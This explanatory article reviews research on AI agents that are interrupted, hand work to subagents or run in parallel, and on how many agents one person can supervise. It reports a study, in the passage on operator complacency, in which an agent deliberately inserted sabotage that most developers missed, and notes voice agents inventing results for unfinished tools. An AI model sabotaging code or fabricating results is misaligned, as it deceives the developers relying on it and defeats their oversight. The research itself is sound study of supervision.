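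Success also rose with each of the three messages, from 5% to 21%, 36% and 42% for Claude Opus 4.5. The request was incomplete or wrong until the last message arrived, so this rise doesn't show that more interruptions help. The single-message tasks are a fairer comparison because they lead to the same final requests. Claude Opus 4.5 did about 10 to 13 percentage points worse when the changes came in three messages instead of one, while Sonnet and Haiku did about equally well either way. The three-message requests also started further from what the user wanted, so the number of interruptions may not explain the difference.

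Zou and colleagues also measured efficiency by comparing agents that received the message with agents that didn't. For additions, the average number of actions changed by no more than one, but Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 44% more tokens and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 8% more. On tasks where Opus succeeded both with and without the added detail, it took about two fewer actions with the detail, so it was not starting again. For retractions, Opus needed 12 actions on average instead of 20, probably because it could stop trying to meet an unnecessary condition.

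Zou and colleagues conclude that stronger models cope better with late messages than early ones, and that the reverse is true of weaker models, but the evidence is unreliable. The published results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical on all five websites at three of the four interruption points, which suggests a copying error. The conclusion also doesn't fit Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the stronger models, which did best with early messages.

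Details from an old instruction can remain on the page after the user changes it, as happened in one failed run. The agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point to Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. The form still contained the old starting point, so the agent reported times for the wrong route. It would have needed to edit the form and calculate both routes again.

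A benchmark can miss this kind of failure if it scores only what the agent says. *AgentChangeBench* (2025) counts an agent as having recovered from a change of goal once it acknowledges the new goal, and measures its actions and results separately. An agent could therefore acknowledge Randyland, leave the form unchanged and still count as recovered. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) proposes a more useful measure, staleness, which separates agents that fail because they are still pursuing the old goal from those that are bad at the task.

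### Answering the earlier question

*SteerSearch* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared interrupted and uninterrupted work more directly. The researchers took questions that require several searches and split each into a series of user messages that arrived while the agent was searching. A small model based on Qwen2.5-3B and trained to search for answers to single questions averaged 34% on the original questions and 11% on the split versions. A similar model based on Qwen3-4B fell from 41% to 37%.

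The agents often found the right evidence but answered an earlier question. For example, a user might ask which team Louis Dunbar played for and then, during the search, ask how many countries that team has played in. The agent has to remember that the team is the Harlem Globetrotters but answer with the number of countries. When Thakur and colleagues included interrupted searches in training, scores on split questions rose to 31% and 45%, and scores on ordinary questions did not fall. Much of the failure therefore came from training the models only on fixed questions.

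Commercial agents also lose track of earlier requests. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five voice agents released or updated between February and October 2026. A simulated user asked for five pieces of information at once, and the agents reported all five in 80% of cases on average. When the user added a sixth request while the tools were still running, the agents reported all six in only 59% of cases. If each agent had kept its own success rate per result, having six results to report instead of five would have lowered the average to about 77%. The extra result therefore doesn't explain most of the drop, unless the sixth request was harder than the others. Three of the agents reported the added result every time, so their incomplete reports were missing something the user had asked for earlier.

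When the user withdrew a request, GPT Live 1.0 still reported the unwanted result in 60% of cases. After every kind of change, Grok Voice 3.0 and Gemini 3.8 Live sometimes invented results for tools that were still running. There were only 20 cases of each kind per agent, so small differences between agents mean little.

Sometimes an agent should change nothing when a new message arrives. Zeng, Ou and colleagues' benchmark specifies what an agent must change, preserve, avoid and recheck when a subagent's result arrives. In one task, a seller's old offer arrives after the agent has agreed on a price of $42, and the agent should ignore the offer. On this benchmark, agents scored lowest when a subagent's report arrived twice, averaging 8.6 out of 100, with runs that ended before the second report arrived counted as zero. Instructing three agents to rebuild their whole plan after every result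 raised their overall scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points.

### Switching tasks in one conversation

An unrelated request adds text to the context that is irrelevant to the original task. *LLM Task Interference* (2024) found that models with 7 billion to 175 billion parameters could lose accuracy when a conversation switched from one task to another. In its example, a series of questions about the sentiment of short texts leads a model to get an algebra problem wrong.

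*Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) measures the effect of a switch, in percent, as

Δ = 100 × (E_switch − E_same) / E_same,

where E_switch is the score after a different task and E_same is the score after examples of the same task. This can exaggerate the harm, because earlier examples of the same task may help the model. Suppose a model scores 60 with no history, 70 after examples of the same task and 60 after a different task. The formula gives a loss of 14%, although the different task did no harm at all.

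Rodionov and colleagues' test with an unrelated earlier question avoids this issue because it compares the results with those for the same maths problem given on its own. But the models were starting a new problem, while an agent that answers a question about the post office also has to return to the order.

*IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests six kinds of interruption in simulated customer-service calls, including unrelated requests. After an unrelated request, the agent should deal with the new topic and then return to the procedure without mixing the two. Across all six kinds, the best of 27 model configurations met every recovery criterion only 70% of the time. When the caller just said "mm-hm", which required no answer, OpenAI's models continued the sentence correctly in at most 31% of cases, compared with 62% to 68% for the Gemini 2.5 models. The benchmark scores only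 the first response after the interruption, so it doesn't show how often agents would eventually return to the right step.

### Pausing and resuming

He and colleagues also interrupted the voice agents partway through reading out a list of five results. The user either asked for a pause or asked a follow-up question about the results. The agents had instructions to finish the list afterwards.

| | Resumed after a pause | Resumed after a question | Information missing after a pause | Information missing after a question |
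|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Live 1.0 | 100% | 90% | 0% | 7% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 95% | 55% | 6% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 90% | 70% | 43% | 66% |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 80% | 30% | 8% | 61% |
| GPT Realtime 2 | 5% | 0% | 78% | 80% |

Every agent answered the question, but on average they returned to the list only 49% of the time, compared with 74% after a pause. A question gives the agent another task, and nothing prompts it to continue the list after it answers. Some agents resumed in the wrong place. He and colleagues suggest that an agent may assume the user has heard everything it has sent, including audio the device hadn't played yet. Current systems can largely avoid both problems, as GPT Live 1.0 does.

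When an agent that works through text and files is interrupted, its harness has to restore the session correctly. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, saves the full conversation after every turn so that a stopped agent can continue. A crash can still leave a tool call in this record without a result. If that call was a payment, the agent has to check whether it went through before trying again. When the harness saves the right information, a stop may have little effect on the work. In a test of *ADEMA* (2026), a system for long research tasks, one workflow completed 89.0% of its deliverables after a forced stop and 89.6% without one, though a single test can't show how often recovery works.

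### How people resume interrupted work

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people. In 2002, Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton proposed that every goal in memory has a level of activation that determines how easily a person can recall it. When an interruption begins, the old goal's activation starts to fade, and the new task's goals compete with it. People can strengthen the old goal by rehearsing it, and cues in their surroundings, such as an open document, can help them retrieve it.

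Researchers test this account by measuring the resumption lag, the time between the end of an interruption and the person's first action on the original task. In one experiment, people who had eight seconds' warning before an interruption resumed faster than people who had none, because they used the time to prepare. Trafton and other colleagues later tested interruptions of different lengths, up to a minute, and found that people took longer to resume after longer interruptions and after demanding ones that left little chance to rehearse.

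Even short interruptions can make people lose their place. In 2014, Altmann, Trafton and David Hambrick had people repeat a fixed sequence of steps and interrupted them for 4.4 seconds on average. The interruptions tripled how often people did the wrong step next, but did not increase mistakes within the steps.

The idea of fading goals applies to agents only by analogy, because an agent's saved context is the same after an hour as after a second, although the files or prices it describes may have changed. For an agent, the closest equivalent to a longer interruption is one that adds more text. Irrelevant text can shorten a model's reasoning, but Rodionov and colleagues didn't test whether models could return to a suspended task. The missing items in the voice agents' lists resemble people losing their place, but they may have a different cause, such as the unplayed audio.

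Records of an agent's earlier work are a more direct counterpart to cues. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) stopped a coding agent at 181 points in 75 tasks and had a new agent continue. The new agent received the files either alone or with one of three records of the earlier work: the full log, a written summary or a structured note. The table shows the results when both agents used the same Qwen model. Its step counts include the agent's actions and the results it received.

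| | Tasks solved | Typical number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% | 99 |
| Files and full log | 52.5% | 41 |
| Files and summary | 51.4% | 53 |
| Files and structured note | 50.8% | 55 |

The new agent could see from the files alone what had changed but not why, so it had to repeat much of the earlier investigation. The notes saved a lot of this work, but for two of the three models that took over, the gain in success rate was small enough to be due to chance. The third, Devstral, solved 34.3% of tasks with the files alone and about 44% with notes.

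These agents had none of the original context, so the notes both replaced lost information and pointed to the next step. An agent that resumes with its full context should need such notes less. If work may stop unexpectedly, a developer can have the agent keep a short record of its changes, the tests it has run and what remains uncertain.

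## Dividing the work among several agents

An agent can also choose to hand part of its work to subagents that start with a clean context. The developer's assistant could give the sales file to one subagent and the bug to another while it looks after the build. The subagent working on the bug would have only one task to reason about, and a short context without the build log or any mistakes made in the sales file.

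Dividing the work also has drawbacks. The assistant has to explain each job, and a subagent can't use anything the explanation leaves out. Two subagents may edit the same code in incompatible ways. A subagent may have to wait for another's result, and the assistant has to merge the pieces at the end. Subagents on the same machine also compete for its memory.

### When a fresh context is worth a handover

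*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) measured both sides of this trade-off. In its experiment, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, kept the running balance of an account, one transaction at a time. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by number, such as an instruction to reverse a deposit from several steps before. Either a single agent worked through the whole ledger, or a new agent took over every five transactions, starting from a short note with the balance, any money on hold and the last 12 transactions. The table shows how often the final balance was exactly right, over 100 ledgers of each length.

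| Transactions | One agent | New agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The single agent's error rate rose from 2.7% of steps when its context was below 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000. The new agents never had long contexts, and they failed on a little over 3% of the steps that didn't depend on an earlier balance. The handovers therefore removed much of the loss caused by the rising error rate, but even a 3% rate ruins most long ledgers because errors accumulate. The single agent could also see its own earlier mistakes, so the test doesn't separate the effect of context length from that of self-conditioning.

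The same reasoning gives a rough rule for how often to hand over. Suppose each handover adds h to the chance of failure, and each further step in the same context raises the error rate per step by r. An agent that does m steps then loses about h/m per step to the handover and rm/2 per step to its growing context. The total is smallest when

m = √(2h/r).

Anchan and Sen estimated h at about 0.036 and r at about 0.0032, which gives just under five steps. The estimate of h is so imprecise that its margin of error includes zero. A model that handles long contexts better has a smaller r, so it should hand over less often.

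These agents worked one after another, so the gain came from resetting the context rather than from using several agents. A single agent that cleared its context and kept the same notes would benefit just as much.

### How much time a team can save

Agents that work at the same time can also finish sooner, but only on the parts of a job that don't have to wait for one another. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the greatest possible speed-up:

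speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N),

where p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and N is the number of agents. If a job takes one agent 100 minutes and 90% of it can run in parallel, five agents need at least 10 + 90/5 = 28 minutes, which is 3.6 times faster.

| Share of work that can run in parallel | 2 agents | 5 agents | Any number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 times | 3.6 times | 10 times |
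| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of agents follow this law. Teams of one to five agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, worked on 20 programming subtasks that made up a small project, such as a library of maths functions. In the most parallel version, 18 of the subtasks were independent. In a mixed version, ten formed a chain in which each depended on the one before. In the most serial version, 16 depended on one another.

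When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, speed-ups followed the predicted order, with teams gaining most on the parallel version and almost nothing on the serial one. On the parallel version, the Claude teams came close to the limit, while the Gemini and GPT teams fell short of it.

The teams did much worse when the agents had to divide the subtasks among themselves. The table shows medians across all versions of the projects.

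| | Assigned in advance | Chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests during the work | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent in each round | 2.6 seconds | 1.4 seconds |

A speed of 0.88 means a typical team took longer than one agent would have alone. Agents wrote to the same file at the same time, replaced files that others had finished, and started subtasks before the code they depended on existed. They also spent whole rounds exchanging messages without completing anything. The teams' one advantage was that a fast agent could pick up work that a slow one hadn't reached.

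Assigning the work in advance may be harder in practice than in this study, because Mieczkowski and colleagues already knew which subtasks depended on which. A coordinating agent would have to work this out and could get it wrong. Even good assignments don't make a serial job worth sharing. On the serial versions, teams with assigned work used 5.8 times as many tokens on average and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

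### Edits that work alone but not together

Agents can undo each other's work even when each has a clear job. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* with 155 pairs of requests for changes to the same program. In one of their simplified examples, one developer wants sorting to ignore capital letters and another wants an option to sort in descending order. Both agents rewrite the same line, and each version works, but the program can keep only one.

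Requests like these are contradictory, although a careful programmer could satisfy both. Other pairs are complementary, meaning the two pieces of code have to fit together. They won't fit if, for instance, one agent writes a function that returns a list and the other writes code that expects a dictionary.

| Claude Opus 4.8 | One agent with both requests | Two agents, unaware of each other |
|---|---|---|
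| Contradictory requests | 62% | 16% |
| Complementary requests | 86% | 57% |

Telling the agents about each other didn't help significantly, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. Their messages were usually about the right things, but the agents read them too late or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. Taking turns worked better for contradictory requests because the second agent could see what the first had done, but it lost the time saved by working in parallel.

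Mediratta and colleagues chose requests that interact, so the figures don't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary projects. These conflicts can be hard to notice because version-control software combines changes by comparing lines of text, and it may accept two edits that break the program when combined. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) is a benchmark for this case, and uses hidden tests to find failures after a clean merge.

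*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) proposes giving each agent its own files and fixing the merge order beforehand. It argues that a warning after a conflicting edit comes too late, because agents work within seconds. Separate files would prevent the clash over sorting but not the mismatch between a list and a dictionary, which can occur across two files, so the plan also has to specify what each piece of code must return.

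### Which tasks gain from a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, agents work separately and the software simply joins their outputs. In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out the work and checks the results. The other two kinds let agents debate with each other, one without a coordinator and one with. The table shows average success rates, some of them calculated from the reported percentage changes.

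| | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Workplace tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Only financial analysis gained much from using a team. To assess a merger, one agent can read the news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can study the effect on its operations, without waiting for one another. Crafting an item in Minecraft takes a few steps, each of which depends on the last. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item, while a team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see. Teams also had the same total budget as a single agent, so each member could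 do less. A user who pays for more computation might see smaller losses.

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, but the evidence for this threshold is weaker than they suggest. Because they had only six benchmarks, they also ran a stricter analysis that treats results from the same benchmark as related. They describe the threshold as the finding that best survives this analysis, but it supports only the result that systems do better on tasks where single agents do well. It does not confirm that adding agents helps less when a single agent already does well. The table doesn't show a clean break at 45% either, since centralised teams did no better than a single agent on web research and worse on command-line tasks.

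In the study's best-known figures, independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in each run, and don't mean that teams fail 17 times as often. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, independent teams on 63.0% and centralised teams on 53.7%, so an independent team was about 1.2 times as likely to fail as a single agent. Checking seems to catch some kinds of mistake, since agents in centralised teams overlooked earlier information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% in independent teams.

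Newer models show a similar divide between tasks. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with three existing team methods and their own, SAIGE. The table shows scores out of 100 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| | One agent | Existing team methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
| Building a program from a description | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
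| Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Everyday tasks | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

SAIGE creates a subagent only where it predicts that a single result will connect one part of the work to the rest. The sales file fits this condition because the developer's assistant needs only the finished table of categories. But in fixing the bug, the diagnosis, the edit and the tests all depend on details of one another. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the existing methods again lost on both coding benchmarks and mostly gained on the other two.

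Adding agents doesn't reliably help. On the everyday tasks, SAIGE scored 62.5 with at most two agents, 71.8 with four and 64.0 with six, and scores fell when subagents could create subagents of their own. Yuan and colleagues suggest that four works well because these tasks average 2.8 such connections, which divide the work into about four parts. Kim and colleagues, however, found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with around eight agents, but that doesn't show that eight produce the best work.

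### A million steps without an error

Splitting a task makes each part easier to check, though it doesn't by itself stop errors from accumulating. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this approach to an extreme with a system called MAKER. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1).

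MAKER makes each move as follows:

1. A fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before it answers, receives the strategy, the position of every disk and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position.
2. The software discards the answer if it is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since such answers are more often wrong.
3. The software repeats the call until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
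4. The winning move and the resulting position go to the next step, and everything else is dropped.

Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and wrong answers always agree with each other, which is the worst case for a vote. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins a step with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect run.

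| Lead required | If each answer is right 99% of the time | If each answer is right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (no real voting) | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 2 votes | Almost 0% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 98.9% | Over 99.99% |

GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one error per 1,000 steps, so a lead of three was enough for MAKER to complete the puzzle without a mistake. This took more than three million model calls. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a puzzle a thousand times as long would need a lead of four at the same error rate.

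The method works only if the steps are small. If each answer covered many moves, two answers would rarely be identical, and the software would need far more answers to find a winner. With m moves per answer and an accuracy of p per move, the cost rises by a factor of about 1/p^(m − 1) for the same lead. At 99.9% accuracy, the factor is about 2.7 for 1,000 moves per answer and about 22,000 for 10,000.

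The steps also have to be known in advance. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy, so it never had to decide how to solve the puzzle. (A short program can solve it too, but they wanted to test whether a model could carry out a long plan.) In most agent work, deciding what to do next is a large part of the job.

Each step must also be checkable independently of the others. In the puzzle, the model needs only the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move to choose the next move, and software can tell at once whether two answers match. Anchan and Sen point out that a million handovers leave almost no room for loss. If only one in 100,000 dropped something essential, a run would have less than a 0.01% chance of succeeding. A summary of a debugging session can't be that reliable. Two correct fixes for the same bug may also look different, so the software couldn't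 count them as votes for the same answer.

Voting also can't correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. If one step in 100,000 had this problem, the puzzle would contain about ten such steps, and more votes would only confirm the wrong moves. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves more generally that correlated errors leave a minimum error rate that no number of voters can remove. In MAKER, discarding suspicious answers reduced how often the first two votes on a step were both wrong, but one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

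The developer's assistant could use step-level voting to categorise the 100 products, because labelling each one is a small job and category labels are easy to compare. A product with a misleading description might still get the same wrong label every time.

### Several attempts at the same task

Instead of dividing a task, several agents can each attempt all of it in parallel, and the user keeps one result. Amdahl's law doesn't limit this approach, since no agent waits for another. It saves time because some attempts happen to take a shorter route.

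Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, ran three attempts at once on each of 165 questions that require web searches and other tools. A small team of agents based on GPT-4o made each attempt. Keeping the first answer was 1.6 to 1.8 times faster than making a single attempt and cost 1.7 to 1.8 times as much, with about the same number of correct answers. Waiting for all three and having a model choose the final answer solved about nine more questions, at roughly three times the cost. Asking for three different plans worked no better than generating a plan three times, perhaps because the model added unnecessary steps to make the plans differ.

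The gain in accuracy depends on recognising the right answer, so this approach suits a bug fix with good tests better than a report, where someone has to read every version. Each attempt also needs its own copy of the files. Only the chosen attempt should take actions that affect the outside world, such as placing an order.

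## How many agents one person can supervise

Separate sessions keep each agent's context short, but somebody still has to answer the agents' questions and check their results. Suppose the developer runs one agent on the sales file, one on the bug and one on the build. While the developer is reading through product categories, the agent working on the bug stops to ask which of two fixes to use. It sits idle until the developer notices, and the developer then has to remember what the bug was. An agent that manages its own queue of tasks avoids some of these delays, but it still needs the developer to settle some questions.

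### Why people slow down when tasks overlap

When two signals come in quick succession, people respond more slowly to the second, even if both tasks are simple. The psychologist Alan Welford explained this in 1952 by proposing that people have a single channel for decisions. Harold Pashler's 1994 review of later experiments placed the bottleneck at the stage of choosing a response. People can perceive the second signal while they deal with the first, but they can't choose both responses at once.

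Suppose a person needs 100 milliseconds to perceive a signal, 200 to choose a response and 100 to carry it out. If a second signal comes 50 milliseconds after the first, the person perceives it by 150 milliseconds but can't start choosing a response until 300, when the first choice is finished. The second response is therefore complete at 600 milliseconds, which is 550 after its signal instead of the usual 400. If the signals are 200 milliseconds apart, there is no delay. Decisions about agents take minutes, so the wait is much longer. Research on interruptions has found that people also need time to pick up a task they have left.

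Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, developed from 1980 onwards, holds that two tasks interfere most when they need the same mental resources. It distinguishes seeing from hearing, words from spatial information, and perceiving and thinking from responding. For example, a driver can listen to directions but can't safely read them. Supervising several coding agents is close to the worst case, because the developer has to read text and make a decision about it in every session. A sound when an agent needs help at least uses hearing instead of sight.

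Researchers often measure how demanding a task feels with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. They then compare the six factors in all 15 possible pairs and choose which of each pair contributed more to the workload. A factor's weight is the number of times it was chosen.

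| | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Effort | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Time pressure | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Performance (higher is worse) | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In this invented example, the products add up to 1,000, and dividing by 15 gives a workload of about 67. The index measures how hard the work felt, so a person who has stopped checking carefully may report a low workload while missing errors.

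As with people, a language model's tasks can interfere with each other when they share a prompt. But a model doesn't tire, and a developer can start a second copy with its full capacity available for the second task. Developers can't duplicate their own attention this way, so it increasingly limits the work as agents become cheaper and more numerous.

### Fan-out

Research on robots offers a way to estimate that limit. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. If each intervention takes a time IT, one robot uses up this share of the operator's time:

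IT / (IT + NT).

Fan-out, the number of robots that one person can keep usefully occupied, is the inverse of this share:

FO = (IT + NT) / IT = NT/IT + 1.

If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 20/5 + 1 = 5. The developer spends 5 minutes with each agent in turn, and by the time the fifth is running again, the first has just finished its 20 minutes.

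Neglect time is hard to measure. Olsen and Goodrich note that a robot can approach its target quickly while heading into a dead end. Likewise, a coding agent that has misdiagnosed a problem can produce working code for an hour, so it may stop doing useful work long before it stops to ask for help. Neglect time also depends on the person, because an operator who doesn't trust a robot steps in sooner. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) argues that older fan-out models are too optimistic partly because their variables don't separate what the robot can do from how the person behaves.

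A higher fan-out doesn't always mean more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time. A faster model shortens it. If the 20 minutes of work take only 10, fan-out falls from 5 to 3, but the developer still handles 12 interventions an hour and each produces the same amount of work, so three agents now produce as much as five did. To get more done, the developer needs agents that achieve more between interventions, or shorter interventions.

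Better instructions can lengthen neglect time, but they take time to write. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that accepts commands in formal logic and can then reason for itself for a long time. Writing the commands might take so long that the operator would be better off with a simpler robot.

### Waiting and regaining the thread

The basic formula assumes that the developer turns to each agent the moment it stops and knows at once what it was doing. In 2008, Mary Cummings and P. J. Mitchell added the time that vehicles spend waiting (WT):

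FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

They included the time a vehicle waits while the operator gets reoriented, while it queues behind other vehicles, and while the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. In the example, adding 5 minutes of waiting to each intervention reduces fan-out from 5 to 20/10 + 1 = 3. In their simulation of drones, including the waits lowered predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators failed to notice that a drone needed help. Even in a highly automated system, where operators mostly had only to veto bad decisions, predicted capacity was 36% lower.

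The formula counts the time a person spends getting reoriented in the same way as the time an agent waits in a queue while the person is busy with another agent. Only the reorienting adds to the person's work. Because the formula also counts the waiting, it estimates how many agents a person can supervise without leaving the agents idle for long. A developer who doesn't mind idle agents can run more of them, but gains little by it.

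The table uses a standard queueing model, originally developed for a mechanic who looks after several machines. It keeps the averages of 20 and 5 minutes but lets the actual times vary at random, following exponential distributions. It leaves out the time the supervisor needs to remember where a task stood.

| Agents | Working at any moment | Waiting for attention | Share of the person's time spent on interventions |
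|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 20% |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 55% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 80% |
| 8 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 97% |

If five agents needed help at perfectly spaced times, four would always be working while the developer helped the fifth. The average drops to 3.2 when they need help at random times, and each one waits about six minutes for the developer. Adding three more agents raises that average by only 0.7 and leaves the developer almost no time for anything else.

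A developer can measure this limit directly. Olsen and Goodrich suggest adding robots until performance stops improving, or giving a person more robots than they can use and counting how many are active on average. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood calculate the interaction effort from the measured fan-out, since most of that effort is thinking and therefore hard to observe. If a developer can keep only three agents busy and each works alone for 20 minutes, each intervention must take 20/(3 − 1) = 10 minutes, even if the developer spends only five of them typing.

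### What studies of drone operators found

In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) compared a study of air traffic control and experiments in which one person controlled several vehicles. The number of vehicles per person rose from one to 12 as software took over more of the work.

| What the person still had to do | Most vehicles controlled |
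|---|---|
| Navigate and manage the mission, with only basic flight control automated | 1 |
| The same, with an autopilot or automatic alerts | 2 |
| Approve or choose among the software's plans | 4 to 5 |
| Set high-level goals for search munitions that coordinate among themselves | 8 |
| Redirect cruise missiles that navigate for themselves | 12 |

These maximums are rough. All the experiments used simulators, and most relied on experts to judge whether the operator's performance was acceptable. Cruise missiles also fly fast and don't come back, so operators have little time to intervene. The researchers chose the automation levels after the fact, and the studies differed in several other ways.

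One simulation did measure performance, based on fuel, missed targets and delays. Operators did best with two to four drones and significantly worse with more than about five. The limit also depended on the pace of the mission. When little was happening, operators did well whatever help the software gave them. An average neglect time doesn't show when problems cluster. A developer may easily supervise five agents that need no attention, but struggle when three of them hit problems in the same ten minutes.

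All but one of the experiments used vehicles of a single type. Cummings and colleagues suspect that the variety of tasks may limit an operator more than the number of tasks. If so, 12 agents each categorising a batch of products would be easier to supervise than four working on unrelated bugs, even if the neglect and interaction times were the same.

### Checking less carefully when agents are usually right

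Fan-out measures how many agents a person can keep running, but it doesn't measure how well the person checks their work. People check automated systems less carefully when the systems are usually right and other tasks compete for their attention. In a 2010 review of the evidence, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey call this complacency. They found it in both experts and novices, and simple practice didn't remove it. They also describe automation bias, in which people follow a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it.

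In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people tracked a moving target and managed fuel while software monitored the engines. They also had to catch the faults that the software missed. Participants whose software stayed equally reliable throughout caught far fewer of these faults than those whose software alternated between more and less reliable periods. When monitoring was the only task, people caught faults efficiently with either kind of software. The difference therefore depended on competing tasks, which a developer supervising several agents always has.

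Attention also declines when people watch for rare events over long periods. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Supervising an agent that makes a serious mistake once a day is a similar task.

A better agent can therefore leave more errors unnoticed. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent makes mistakes in 10% of its results and the developer catches 80% of them, so 2% of the results contain an unnoticed mistake. A new model halves the error rate to 5%, but the developer checks less carefully and catches only 30% of the mistakes, so the share with an unnoticed mistake rises to 3.5%. This is why a developer can't work out how many sessions are safe to run from the agent's error rate alone.

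Cummings and colleagues describe cases with worse consequences. In one drone experiment, operators got used to accepting the software's usually correct proposals, and attacks on non-targets increased when the software did more of the work. In the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system gave its operators about 15 seconds to veto a decision to fire. It shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Confusing displays and a lack of operator training contributed, along with complacency.

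Developers face the same problem with coding agents. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Jingheng Ye and colleagues in which an agent inserted sabotage into code while more than 100 developers worked with it. Of these developers, 94% failed to detect the sabotage. When a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code. The most common reason was that they had barely reviewed the code. Deliberate sabotage may be harder to spot than an honest mistake, but the warnings should have offset some of that difference.

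A developer can't read everything the agents write, either. Long and colleagues cite measurements showing that a coding agent produces 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads about five. Even one agent can therefore write six to nine times as fast as a person can read.

### What developers do while agents work

Long and colleagues at Microsoft Research interviewed 14 developers and researchers from their own organisation in June 2026, all of whom regularly ran several coding sessions at once. Most typically worked with two to four sessions, most commonly three. The highest number each person had run ranged from three to eight, except for one who had handed small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud.

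The developers usually started extra sessions to fill the time while another agent worked. One developer with five or six sessions was nearly always answering questions or redirecting an agent. Another had forgotten what they told the first agent by the time they returned to it. The developers most often missed errors and requests for clarification, which needed the fastest response.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed supervision directly. They watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents for about 40 minutes on tasks from their own projects, then had them draw diagrams of how they supervised the work. From these the researchers derived seven stages:

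1. Plan: decide what the agent should do, what it mustn't touch and how to tell when it has finished.
2. Monitor: follow the agent as it works.
3. Wait: leave it running and do something else, such as supervising another agent.
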